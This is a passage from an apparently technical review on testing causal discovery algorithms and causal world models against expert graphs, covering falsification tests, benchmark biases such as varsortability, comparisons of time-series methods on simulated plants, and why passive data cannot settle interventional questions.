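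The experiments are hard to interpret. According to Mooij and Heskes, most of the chemicals changed how strongly a molecule affects other molecules (its activity), not the amount of it that the instrument measures. Narrowing the steam pipe just behind the valve would be the equivalent in the tank. The log still records the valve's true position, but each position now delivers less steam. This changes the equation for T but not the equation for V, so an analyst who treats it as an intervention on V misreads the experiment. An earlier analysis that Mooij and Heskes cite concluded instead that the chemicals acted on several molecules at once.

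Each cell was also measured only once, so the data have no time order. Mooij and Heskes have to assume that every cell had reached equilibrium before the measurement.

More recently, *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026) tested four disputed links with a new method and three existing ones. For three of the links, no method found support in the data for the consensus arrow. Those arrows may still be right, since the biologists' evidence came from other experiments and a real effect may be too weak to detect in these cells.

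Small changes to the expert graph can affect which algorithm ranks higher. In Petersen's comparison on these data, the structural Hamming distances of NOTEARS and PC differed by only one, so adding or removing one or two arrows could reverse their order.

### Shuffling the names

Several tests can find faults in a graph even when the true graph is unknown. One is the permutation test of Eulig and colleagues. A graph implies that each variable, once its direct causes are known, is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it. The test counts how many of these independences fail in the data, then shuffles the variables' names on the graph many times and repeats the count for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original.

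The raw count of failed independences is hard to interpret without the shuffled graphs. Independence tests give false alarms, and real data contain unrecorded common causes, so even a good graph will have some failures. In a dataset on cars and their fuel consumption, half of the independences implied by the consensus graph failed, but hardly any shuffled graph had so few failures. For the Sachs network only 8% failed, but the p-value was higher, at 0.031.

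Small graphs are difficult to test this way. The rewired tank, whose controller reads the inflow, has the arrows D→V, D→T, V→T and T→Q. This graph implies only that Q is independent of D given T, and of V given T. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names, two imply exactly these independences, the original and the one that swaps D and V. Even with unlimited data, the p-value can't fall below 2/24, or about 0.083. Eulig and colleagues therefore calculate this share first, and treat a graph as testable only if the share is small enough.

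Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts with partial knowledge. One kind knew every arrow among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On simulated systems, experts who knew 60% of the variables did not beat the shuffled graphs at the 1% significance level. On three real datasets, even experts who knew 80% did not beat them at the 5% level. They conclude that "better than random" is a surprisingly high bar.

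In another sense the test is lenient, because a graph can beat random graphs and still contain many mistakes. A second kind of simulated expert started from the true graph and added, removed or reversed arrows. On the simulated systems, the test consistently rejected these graphs only once there were one and a half times as many errors as true arrows. Eulig and colleagues therefore call a graph that passes corroborated, not verified. The method also requires a graph without loops, so it can't test the cryoplant's key as it stands.

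### Learning from accidents

A fault in a plant is a kind of unplanned experiment. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use a single fault to test a graph. For each variable $x_i$, they calculate how surprising its value is given the values of its direct causes:

$$S_i = -\log P(\text{a value at least as extreme as } x_i \mid \text{its direct causes})$$

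If the graph is correct, these scores should look ordinary everywhere except where the fault began. A very high score elsewhere means that the supposed causes can't explain what happened. One version of the test uses the highest score, $S_{\max}$, among the $L$ variables where the fault did not begin:

$$p = 1-(1-e^{-S_{\max}})^L$$

Suppose a heating fault in the rewired tank sends the temperature far above normal, and the product's quality drops to a level that normally occurs once in 10,000 readings. D and V stay normal. If the engineers forgot the arrow T→Q, Q has no causes in their graph, so Q's score is $-\log(0.0001)$, or about 9.2. With three variables besides T, the p-value is $1-0.9999^3$, or about 0.0003, and the test rejects the graph. With T→Q included, the poor quality is expected at that temperature.

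The researchers summarise the idea as "weak outliers rarely cause strong ones". They present their tests as the first that can use a single outlier to check whether a given graph is the true one, while controlling the rate of false alarms and detecting a broad class of errors. For a plant, needing only one outlier is a big advantage over tests that need many repeated faults.

The test is much better at finding missing arrows than false ones. If the engineers had added a false arrow V→Q, the test result would not change, because the valve's position adds no information about quality once we know the temperature. A fault also provides little evidence about the parts of the plant it doesn't reach.

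There are practical difficulties too. The graph can't have loops, and the analyst needs to know where the fault began, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have begun. The analyst also has to estimate what quality to expect at temperatures that almost never appear in the plant's log. Orchard and colleagues offer a version that avoids these estimates, but it assumes that no two variables are connected by more than one path. Even the small rewired tank violates this assumption, because D affects T both directly and through V.

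### Looking for contradictions

Faller and colleagues test an algorithm by running it on different subsets of the variables and checking whether one larger graph could have produced all the results. If the algorithm returns X→Y when $Z_1$ is included and Y→X when $Z_2$ is included instead, at least one answer is wrong. With unlimited data, an algorithm whose assumptions hold never produces such contradictions. In experiments where the true graph was known, algorithms with more contradictions also tended to have a higher SHD.

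However, an algorithm can be consistent and still useless. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by a simple statistic, draws an arrow from each to all later ones, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never conflict, because they imply almost nothing about the effects of interventions. An algorithm can also return the correct graph for the full set of variables but contradict itself on a subset. The test therefore measures how far to trust an algorithm and doesn't directly check an expert's graph.

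But the same idea could work for experts. One could ask the tank's engineers for a second graph without the temperature, and compare it with the result of applying the rule for removing variables to their first graph. If they omit D→V from the second graph, they have contradicted themselves.

Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, start from causal claims about pairs of variables, which people may find easier to judge than a whole graph. If the effects are linear and there are no loops, a complete set of pairwise claims determines one causal model. Jahn and Janzing calculate how much extra confounding this model needs to reproduce the correlations in the data. Claims that require more extra confounding are less plausible.

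Suppose someone studies the tank with its controller switched off and puts all variables on a common scale. An expert claims total effects of 0.8 for the valve on temperature, 0.5 for temperature on quality, and 0.1 for the valve on quality. The path through temperature contributes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so the claims imply that the valve's direct effect on quality is $0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3$. If the observed correlation between valve and quality is 0.4, a hidden common cause must account for the remaining 0.3. It is simpler to suppose that the third claim is wrong and the valve's total effect on quality is 0.4.

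Jahn and Janzing also propose a score for claims that give only directions, and they apply their methods to causal claims by language models. They report evidence that both scores can usually separate correct claims from incorrect ones. But a set of false claims can fit together perfectly. If the expert had reversed the direction of every effect and claimed that quality affects temperature by 0.5, temperature affects the valve by 0.8 and quality affects the valve by 0.4, the claims would explain the same correlations without any confounding. A low score doesn't prove that the claims are false, because confounding is sometimes real, as when the same weather affects several rivers.

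### What an experiment adds

An experiment can distinguish these two chains. Forcing the valve open changes the temperature and the quality if the valve is the cause, but changes neither if it is only an effect. In theory, as Brouillard and colleagues note, intervening separately on every variable but one is enough to identify a whole graph without loops, and fewer interventions are often enough.

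Even then, people have to agree on what counts as an intervention. Suppose an engineer forces the valve open and the temperature doesn't rise. A colleague who believes in V→T could reply that the steam pressure must have dropped at the same moment, so the engineer didn't intervene on the valve alone. She may be right, but if she accepts an experiment as valid only when it gives the result she predicted, no experiment can prove her wrong.

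Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to avoid. They consider four reasonable rules for deciding when an action counts as an intervention in a model:

- If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
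- An action that creates dependences the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Anyone who accepts all four is in the colleague's position, where every model that fits the passive data passes every experiment. The engineers can avoid this by counting only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes, or by counting only the simplest action that sets the variable to the desired value. Either way, they should write down which actions count before they see the result. The causal chambers make this easy because the computer has a separate command for each input.

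Testing an expert graph is much harder in a working plant, because operators can move valves and change set points but can't directly set most of the variables in the graph. In the tank, an engineer has to change the temperature through the steam or the inflow, so a test of T→Q also relies on the assumption that steam and inflow affect quality only through temperature. Changing a set point may also move many variables at once, and the other controllers will counteract some of the changes.

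Experiments also take up production time and can be dangerous. Holding a valve open against its controller may spoil a batch or damage equipment, and a plant that cools an accelerator can't easily stop to test each arrow. Small changes are safer, but their effects are harder to distinguish from noise, so the engineers have to repeat them many times. They would probably learn the most by testing the few arrows they disagree on, preferably during commissioning or planned maintenance, when a disturbance does less harm.

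## Does a good score predict success on a different system?

Researchers score a causal discovery algorithm on systems for which experts have already drawn the causal graph, to decide whether to trust it on systems where the graph is unknown. A good score justifies that trust only if the two systems resemble each other in the respects the algorithm relies on. Some of these are among the algorithm's stated assumptions, such as linear effects or no unrecorded common causes. But an algorithm can also rely on features of the test data that its developers never noticed.

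### Sorting by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald found one such feature, as they report in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). In many simulations, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some new noise, so variance builds up along the arrows. Take D→T→Q from the tank, with the controller off and time ignored. If both effects are 1.5 and each variable's own noise has a variance of 1, then

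$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=1,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(T)=1.5^2\times 1+1=3.25,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Q)=1.5^2\times 3.25+1\approx 8.31$$

Sorting the variables by variance gives the correct causal order. Regressing each variable on the earlier ones then gives the correct graph, because D gets zero weight in predicting Q once T is included.

Varsortability is the share of directed paths along which the variance increases from start to end. Here it is 1. If the log recorded temperature in tens of degrees, the tank would behave the same, but the variance of T would fall to about 0.03 and varsortability to 2/3. Sorting by variance would then put T before D and reverse an arrow.

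The researchers simulated 1,000 graphs with 30 variables each. Variance rose quickly along the causal order even when they kept all the effects small, so they conclude that high varsortability is hard to avoid in large simulated graphs.

Some algorithms benefit from this without sorting anything. NOTEARS, the method that DYNOTEARS extends to time series, selects the graph with the smallest total squared error. For D and T, the correct arrow gives an error of 1 + 1 = 2 and the reversed arrow gives 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so NOTEARS selects the correct one. With temperature in tens of degrees, the correct arrow gives 1.01 and the reversed arrow gives 0.34, so it selects the wrong one. Kugler and colleagues suggest that varsortability could explain why NOTEARS recovers directions so well in simulations, even though its theory only guarantees the graph up to Markov equivalence.

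Putting all variables on a common scale removes this pattern but can leave another. R²-sortability uses the share of each variable's variance that the other variables explain. This share doesn't depend on units, and in simulations it also tends to rise along the causal order. In the example, it is 0.69 for D, 0.91 for T and 0.88 for Q, so sorting by it correctly puts D first but reverses T and Q.

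One can easily check whether sorting by variance would have been enough to recover the graph. *Reinforcement Learning for Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2024) reports data with a varsortability close to 0, on which sorting by variance failed in both increasing and decreasing order. The paper's own method recovered the graph almost perfectly on the same data, so sorting by variance doesn't explain its success.

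Kugler and colleagues cite work by Lohse and Wahl (2025) suggesting that some real data are sortable too, and ask why researchers remove the pattern from benchmarks instead of exploiting it. Rivers are an example, since their flow usually increases downstream. But a controlled plant can have the opposite pattern, because a good controller keeps the temperature almost constant while the inflow varies widely. In Ziletti's simulated batch plants, the variable that came first when sorted by variance was a direct cause of the target in 9% of plants, compared with 6% for sorting by explained variance and 13% for random choice.

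### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

A new system will probably violate some of an algorithm's assumptions, so it helps to know which violations matter. For *TCD-Arena*, Stein and colleagues simulated 33 kinds of violation at five levels of severity. Some add a hidden common cause, make effects nonlinear or make the effects of two causal paths nearly cancel. Others degrade the recorded data with noisy readings, missing values or dead sensors. The systems had five or seven variables and 250 or 1,000 time steps. The team tested ten methods, including simple correlation at different lags, in about 30 million runs.

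They divided the SHD by the number of true arrows, so an empty graph scores 1 and lower is better. They used the best cutoff for each result, and for each method the settings that worked best on average. The table shows average errors for the summary graph of lagged effects, depending on how many past steps the method considered:

| Method | Correct number | Too few | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|
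| Linear Granger | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| PCMCI | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Lagged correlation | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

PCMCI does hardly better than correlation. Considering too few past steps nearly doubles the errors of the best methods, while considering too many does little harm. An engineer who doesn't know a plant's longest delay should therefore use a high estimate.

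Settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. On the graph that also includes the lags, NTS-NOTEARS, a nonlinear relative of DYNOTEARS, has an error of 0.45 with its best settings. Averaged over all the settings tried, its error is 0.63, worse than lagged correlation's 0.58. VAR-LiNGAM's error rises only from 0.41 to 0.42, which makes it a safer choice for a new plant, where nobody knows the best settings.

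Stein and colleagues point out that linear Granger also did best on real rivers, and take this as a sign that their simulations capture real complexities. This is encouraging, but the rest of the ranking differs. PCMCI beat DYNOTEARS on all the sets of river pieces compared earlier, but DYNOTEARS is clearly better here. This may be partly because the river results used a different score, AUROC.

The team also left out violations of acyclicity, partly because a system can have loops at one timescale and none at another, so the correct graph is unclear. Their results therefore don't cover a controller that reacts within a single logging interval.

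Two other benchmarks gave conflicting results for neural networks. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods in over 110,000 runs on a linear system and a chaotic one, each with eight complications, including hidden confounders, measurement error and seasonal trends. No method was best in every scenario, but in most scenarios the best method was one of four neural networks.

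In *CausalDynamics*, Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on more than 5,300 graphs from small chaotic systems, networks of such systems, and simplified climate models. On networks with ten nodes, both neural methods had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, while PCMCI+ scored 0.68 and DYNOTEARS 0.66. One of the neural methods, CUTS+, is among the four that Yi and colleagues tested, and the other is a family that includes two more of the four.

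The two papers would lead an engineer to choose different algorithms, and the differences between the systems they tested may fully explain this. But the comparison by Yi and colleagues also gives neural networks an advantage, because it compares the best of four networks with other families that have only one or two members each. Their main results use the settings that worked best on each dataset, although they report similar conclusions with one configuration per method. Herdeanu and colleagues searched for good settings for most of their methods, but not all.

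Both papers suggest that the variance shortcut matters less for time series. Standardising the data changed the AUROC of DYNOTEARS on the ten-node networks only from 0.66 to 0.68. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, most methods performed about as well after standardising as before, and NTS-NOTEARS performed much better. This makes sense if time order already determines the direction of most arrows, because variance then adds less information.

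*CausalDynamics* also reports a meaningless high score. On a model of El Niño, all seven methods reached 0.81 on a measure close to average precision. Their AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.51, so they ranked the arrows no better than chance. The graph is so dense that a random ranking would also score about 0.81.

### A batch plant with adjustable difficulties

Ziletti's generator is closer to what a plant engineer faces. A batch plant repeats one recipe hundreds of times: fill the vessel, heat it, hold, cool and empty. The engineer wants to know which of 20 or 40 recorded variables act directly on a target such as product quality. The others are correlated with quality too. Some affect it only through a direct cause, some share a hidden cause with a direct cause, and some are measured downstream and respond to quality itself.

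The generator has a separate control for each difficulty. Ziletti ran eight methods on 119 configurations, with ten simulated plants for each. In the "combined difficulties", the direct causes account for about 30% of the variation in quality instead of 70%, and affect it only jointly. Confounding, upstream links and downstream responses are also stronger. The table shows how often a method's first choice was a direct cause, and what share of all its choices were direct causes:

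| Method | First choice correct, all configurations | First choice correct, combined difficulties | Precision, all configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granger | 79% | 48% | 0.21 |
| PCMCI+ | 78% | 41% | 0.69 |
| DoubleML | 67% | 19% | 0.72 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 66% | 12% | 0.30 |
| Lagged correlation | 64% | 16% | 0.15 |
| SpaceTime | 63% | 41% | 0.74 |
| DYNOTEARS | 28% | 1% | 1.00 |
| PC | 25% | 13% | 0.30 |
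| Random choice | 13% | 13% | 0.13 |

VAR-LiNGAM, one of the two best methods in *TCD-Arena*, does no better than random choice on Ziletti's plants when the difficulties combine. PCMCI+ was mediocre in *TCD-Arena* but is among the best on the plants. One likely reason is that Ziletti's plants have many more variables, all correlated with the target, so there is more to gain from controlling for the others. *TCD-Arena* also mostly tests one violation at a time. In Ziletti's plants too, PCMCI+, DoubleML and SpaceTime usually cope with single difficulties, but a real plant is likely to have several at once.

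An algorithm may need new cutoffs to work well on a different system. With the cutoffs from its original paper, DYNOTEARS returned nothing for 72% of the plants, though the few variables it did return were almost all correct. With cutoffs ten times lower, it performed about as well as PCMCI+.

The methods also fail in different ways. In one configuration that combined difficulties, lagged correlation ranked a downstream measurement first on all ten plants. An engineer who acted on that ranking would adjust something that has no effect on quality. PCMCI+ returned nothing on four of the ten plants, which is less harmful.

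PCMCI+, DoubleML and SpaceTime stayed surprisingly close to their normal results when a controller was on. The generator's controller holds one direct cause near its target value by moving an actuator such as a coolant valve. Ziletti can set its tightness anywhere from zero, where it is off, to one. However, the actuator is never a candidate, and neither is the disturbance while the controller is on, so the test leaves out the arrows that a controller hides most effectively. In the tank, it would check only whether the algorithm finds T→Q, and not whether it finds D→T.

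Ziletti also notes that when every method fails, the benchmark can't show whether the methods are poor or the data don't contain the answer.

### What a benchmark takes for granted

Besides a scoring measure, the designers of a simulated benchmark have to choose the graph shapes, effect strengths and kind of noise. Kugler and colleagues argue that these choices amount to theoretical assumptions, although researchers rarely present them that way. They illustrate this with two algorithms for data without time order. DirectLiNGAM, like VAR-LiNGAM, uses non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of each arrow. FLOP uses only correlations, so it can identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence. Kugler and colleagues had it pick one of the equivalent graphs at random.

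In the comparison mentioned earlier, FLOP had a lower SHD than DirectLiNGAM on random graphs with 50 variables, even though the 1,000 readings came from linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, as DirectLiNGAM assumes. This happened because random graphs contain many colliders, variables where arrows from two unconnected causes meet. If the tank's operators set the valve without looking at the inflow, D→T←V is a collider. D and V are then independent, but become dependent once we know the temperature. A chain or fork through T would produce the opposite pattern, so we can infer the direction of both arrows from the data. With enough colliders, few equivalent graphs remain, and picking one at random does little harm.

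DirectLiNGAM did best on chains without colliders. Any of the 50 variables could start the chain, with all arrows pointing away from it, and correlations can't distinguish these 50 graphs. FLOP found the links but had to guess their directions. If the true chain starts at one end, choosing the starting variable at random reverses 24.5 of the 49 arrows on average.

A production line looks more like a chain than a random graph, so an engineer who relied on the random-graph result might well choose the wrong algorithm. Graph density and noise distribution also matter, because FLOP gets much worse as the graph becomes denser and DirectLiNGAM fails when the noise is close to Gaussian.

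Kugler and colleagues conjecture that nobody can design a benchmark free of these biases. For example, one recent way of simulating data reduces varsortability but also restricts the effects to a range in which faithfulness is closer to failing. They therefore recommend stating a benchmark's design choices and varying them until each method fails. This seems like good advice even if the conjecture is wrong.

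Tests could instead use real systems, which contain complications that nobody thought to simulate. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues accept this in *Position*, but still consider synthetic experiments necessary. Real systems with known answers are scarce, and only a simulation lets researchers change one condition at a time to see what causes a failure.

An algorithm's stated assumptions are also a poor guide to when it will fail. In one experiment, the data broke the main mathematical assumption of a method called CausalNF, but its errors hardly grew. In another, CausalNF was trained on data that two different causal models could have produced. It kept settling on the same one, so it made large errors whenever the other was correct.

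*Position* also reports problems with simulators fitted to real data. RealCause learns from a real or partly real dataset and generates new data with a known average treatment effect. On a standard dataset with a true effect of 4.02, its developers had reported an error of 0.17. Poinsot and colleagues reproduced this figure, then repeated the fit with 20 random seeds. The average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. Across 100 versions of the dataset, errors averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The ranking of the methods tested on the generated data was also unstable. These results concern estimates of effects, not graphs, but a graph benchmark that fits its equations to real measurements could have similar problems.

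How well a benchmark score predicts success on a different system depends more on how many different systems the benchmark covers than on how many readings it contains. The river benchmark has thousands of small graphs, but they all describe rivers in one country, so a good score is very weak evidence that a method will work on a cryogenic plant. Simulations can cover more kinds of system, but only kinds that someone already knew how to model.

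To narrow the gap, Ziletti suggests that engineers generate simulated plants with roughly the size and difficulties of their own, and test a method on those before applying it to their real log. The simulated plants still lack the real plant's physics, but engineers can at least compare the two point by point.

### When the test resembles the training data

Some newer discovery algorithms are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of simulated systems. Such a network may score well because the test systems resemble its training systems. In *CausalArena*, Li and colleagues looked for this effect in seven pretrained models. For each model, they listed the kinds of graph, effect, noise and starting variable that its developers had documented in the training data. They measured separately, for documented and undocumented kinds, the model's lead over the average of four classical search algorithms.

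FoundCause led the classical algorithms by about 60% on both documented and undocumented kinds. TabCausal led them by 22% on undocumented kinds, about four percentage points less than on documented ones. AVICI had the largest gap between the two, about six points, and trailed the classical algorithms by 25% on undocumented kinds. By this measure, familiarity with the test explains little of the models' performance.

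FoundCause's low F1 on real data, mentioned earlier, suggests that a good score on simulated systems doesn't predict success on real ones. The model had done well even on two more realistic families of simulated systems, with an F1 of 0.63 on everyday processes and 0.52 on systems built around scientific formulas. Mistakes in the expert graphs could lower every model's score, but CDFM, another pretrained model, dropped only from 0.42 on the standard simulations to 0.39 on the same real datasets. It seems more likely that FoundCause did worse because real systems differ from its training data much more than simulations with a new kind of noise do.

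Any published benchmark can become training data for later models. Li and colleagues have therefore released only half of their simulated systems so far, and they designed the benchmark so that they can add new systems.

Language models can have a more direct advantage, since their training data can include the published graphs. A model asked about Raf, Mek and Erk may reproduce the Sachs network from its training data without using the measurements. A high score would then be no evidence that it could work out the graph of an undocumented plant. Replacing the names with meaningless labels prevents this, but it also removes knowledge the model should be allowed to use, such as that steam heats a tank. Testing on newly documented systems, as suggested earlier, avoids this trade-off.

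The cryoplant's expert graph has been public for years, so the cryoplant no longer counts as a new system for recent models. New scenarios can also be a flawed test if language models help to write them, as they did for the everyday processes in *CausalArena*. A language model might guess the arrows in such a scenario correctly because a similar model generated them.

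## What changes when the causal model is inside an AI system?

Every discovery algorithm discussed so far returns a graph over named variables, such as the tank's D, T, V and Q. A learned world model usually returns a prediction or an action. If it contains a causal graph, that graph is implicit in the network's weights, and someone has to extract it before comparing it with an expert graph.

### Extracting a graph before scoring it

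An evaluator first has to decide what the model's variables are, then work out which ones affect which others, and then match them to the variables in the expert graph. The cryoplant test required some of this work, even though its sensors were already labelled, because its expert graph has arrows between subsystems and its log contains sensor readings.

A bad choice of variables can create arrows by itself. Suppose the inflow's deviation D shrinks to 90% of its value at each step, and an unrelated quantity E, say the pressure in another building, shrinks to 50%. Neither acts on the other. A network could store the two as a sum, $s = D + E$, and a difference, $u = D - E$. Its internal coordinates then follow

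$$s_t = 0.7\,s_{t-1} + 0.2\,u_{t-1}, \qquad u_t = 0.2\,s_{t-1} + 0.7\,u_{t-1}$$

The network predicts D and E as well as possible, but the graph of its coordinates, $s$ and $u$, has an arrow in each direction. An evaluator who treated $s$ as D and $u$ as E would report two false arrows because of this extraction error.

Some differences between a model and its reference are harmless. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. Two models may store the blocks in opposite slots and still make the same predictions and decisions. Data often determine a model's latent variables only up to a change of coordinates, like the one that turns D and E into $s$ and $u$. Demanding an exact match therefore makes little sense, but the evaluator has to say in advance which differences to ignore.

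Extraction can also make a score too high. There are 24 ways to match four internal coordinates to the tank's four variables. Trying them all and keeping the best score would use the expert graph to choose the match, just as choosing the best cutoff uses it to set the cutoff.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People may want to show that a discovery method is reliable, that a particular trained model matches a particular system, or that an AI system uses the matching structure when it acts. Evidence for one of these claims can provide no support for another.

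Expert graphs are most useful for judging whether a method is reliable, because they can be used to check its results on many systems. Even a method that usually works can produce a bad model, though. And PCMCI's score on German rivers is no evidence about a neural network trained to predict the tank, because PCMCI didn't produce that network.

If the extraction is sound, an expert graph can also help show that a trained model matches its system, but it can only check the arrows. The arrow V→T doesn't specify whether steam heats or cools the tank, or by how much. A model that got every sign wrong would still have a structural Hamming distance of zero if all its arrows were right. The cryoplant's key doesn't give signs either.

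The expert graph describes only the plant, so it cannot show whether an AI system uses the structure when it acts. A network might represent the effect of steam correctly but choose valve positions by imitating past operators. The graph can help researchers decide what to look for, but they need experiments on the system's behaviour or internals to test whether it uses the structure.

### A predictor that has never seen an override

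Suppose the tank's set point is 80 °C, its valve is normally 40% open, and the product normally gets a quality score of 90. Write T and D as deviations from normal in degrees, and V as a deviation in percentage points. Once everything has settled,

$$T = D + 0.2\,V, \qquad Q = 90 - 2\,T$$

apart from unpredictable noise of about 0.1 degrees in the temperature. If the inflow is 10 degrees too cold, the controller opens the valve by 50 points and the tank returns to 80 °C. If the log holds only settled readings and the controller cancels the inflow exactly, then $D + 0.2V = 0$ in every row.

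If a network trained on this log always predicts 80 °C and a quality of 90, its typical errors are only 0.1 degrees and 0.2 points. Now an operator switches the controller off and fixes the valve at 60%, with the inflow at its normal temperature. The tank warms by $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ degrees and quality falls to 82. The network still predicts 90, so its quality error is 8 points, 40 times the usual size.

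A different network might have learned something else from the same log. Any rule of the form $T = c\,(D + 0.2V)$ fits equally well, whatever the value of $c$, because the bracket is always zero:

| Learned rule | Typical error in the log | Temperature with the valve fixed at 60% | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ (correct) | 0.1 °C | 84 °C | 82 |
| $c = 0$ (always at the set point) | 0.1 °C | 80 °C | 90 |
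| $c = -1$ (wrong sign) | 0.1 °C | 76 °C | 98 |

An AI system that planned with the rule in the last row would open the valve to improve the product but would make it worse. The thermometer reading would show the mistake only after the system had opened the valve, too late to help it choose that action.

Real controllers come close to this ideal case. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated 1,000 seconds of a controller that, like the tank's, keeps adjusting its output while the controlled variable is off target. The output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, although neither acts directly on the other. It had almost no correlation (0.002) with the controlled variable, which it directly affects and is directly affected by. Kennaway argues that a longer recording wouldn't make the missing correlation appear.

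### Why more of the same data doesn't help

The three rules in the table illustrate a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It concerns three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl associated with seeing, doing and imagining. For the tank, they might be:

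- Seeing: how hot is the tank likely to be when the log shows the valve at 60%?
- Doing: how hot will it get if an operator sets the valve to 60%?
- Imagining: the valve was at 60% yesterday and the batch spoiled. Would it have been fine at 40%?

According to the theorem, the answers to all questions of one kind almost never determine the answers to the next kind. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every model there is another that produces exactly the same passive data but gives different answers about some intervention.

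Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that half of all patients receive. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The treatment may do nothing, or a quarter of all patients may recover only if treated, and none of them received it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. Data on more patients from the same hospital would not distinguish the two possibilities, no matter how many were added.

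A neural network large enough to represent the right causal model will not necessarily learn it. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that a suitable kind of network can represent any structural causal model that has no loops and whose variables take finitely many values, including all the model's predictions about interventions. But training the network to match passive data almost never determines those predictions, because other settings of its weights match the data equally well and give different predictions.

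*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) puts a lower limit on the resulting error. Suppose two models fit the data equally well but disagree on 40% of the possible interventions. Any answer a learner gives must then differ from at least one of the models on at least 20% of the interventions, and that model may be the correct one. More data of the same kind can't reduce this error if the models disagree only about situations that never occur in the data.

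They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of each digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. Labels based on colour differed from the shape-based labels just as often, which suggests that the networks had learned to use colour.

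Causal inference is still possible under the theorem if we add assumptions, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, and a causal graph is one of the most useful assumptions. Xia and colleagues build a known graph into the network and then test whether the data and the graph together determine a given effect. An expert graph may therefore be more useful for training a world model than for testing it afterwards. But the graph isn't always enough, since someone who knows that both D and V act on T still can't determine $c$ from the tank's log.

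Data from interventions also help. If the network had moved the valve at random during training, the rules with $c=0$ and $c=-1$ would have made large errors, and training would have corrected them.

### Definitions of a causal world model

*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) defines a causal world model by what it has to predict. An ordinary world model approximates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the distribution of the next state among logged cases with the same state and action. A causal one approximates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, do(a_t))$, the distribution that results from setting the action from outside. This definition doesn't require any particular structure inside the model, so even a lookup table with the right answers would qualify.

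The definition by Kori and Russo asks for more structure. For them, a causal world model consists of:

- a space of observations, such as camera images
- a space of actions
- a space of latent states that describe the entities in a scene and the relations between them, such as the red block leaning on the blue one
- transition probabilities
- a utility function that rates actions and states by the agent's goal

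To predict the next observation $x_{t+1}$, the model infers the latent state $r_t$ from the current observation, predicts how the action changes it, and translates the result back:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) = \int P(x_{t+1} \mid r_{t+1})\; P(r_{t+1} \mid r_t, a_t)\; P(r_t \mid x_t)\; dr_t\, dr_{t+1}$$

A model with these components can still be wrong about interventions. Kori and Russo say that the middle factor describes an action's effect only if the training actions were random, or at least had no unrecorded common cause with the outcome given the state $r_t$. Every action under consideration must also have some chance of occurring in every relevant state. Otherwise the factor is "only a predictive conditional". *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) warns in much the same way against treating a passive predictor as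 a model of interventions.

The tank's log never shows the valve at 60% with a normal inflow, so it fails the requirement that every action must have some chance of occurring. Common causes are a separate problem. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors use a symptom to decide whom to treat. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among treated patients than untreated ones, but treating everyone would lower survival by 15 points compared with treating nobody. A world model can avoid mistaking this association for a benefit of treatment only if its state includes the symptom. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in modular AI systems, where one wrong prediction can pass from module to module.

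### When a simple model summarises a network

Even a correct world model may have millions of internal units, while an expert graph has a few dozen nodes. Causal abstraction is the relation that has to hold for a small causal model to be a correct summary of a large one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it with two maps. The map $\tau$ translates each state of the detailed model $M$ into a state of the simple model $M^*$, and $\omega$ translates interventions on $M$ into interventions on $M^*$. The simple model is an exact summary if, for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ translates,

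$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

where $M_I$ is the detailed model after the intervention and $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the resulting values of all variables. In words, intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening.

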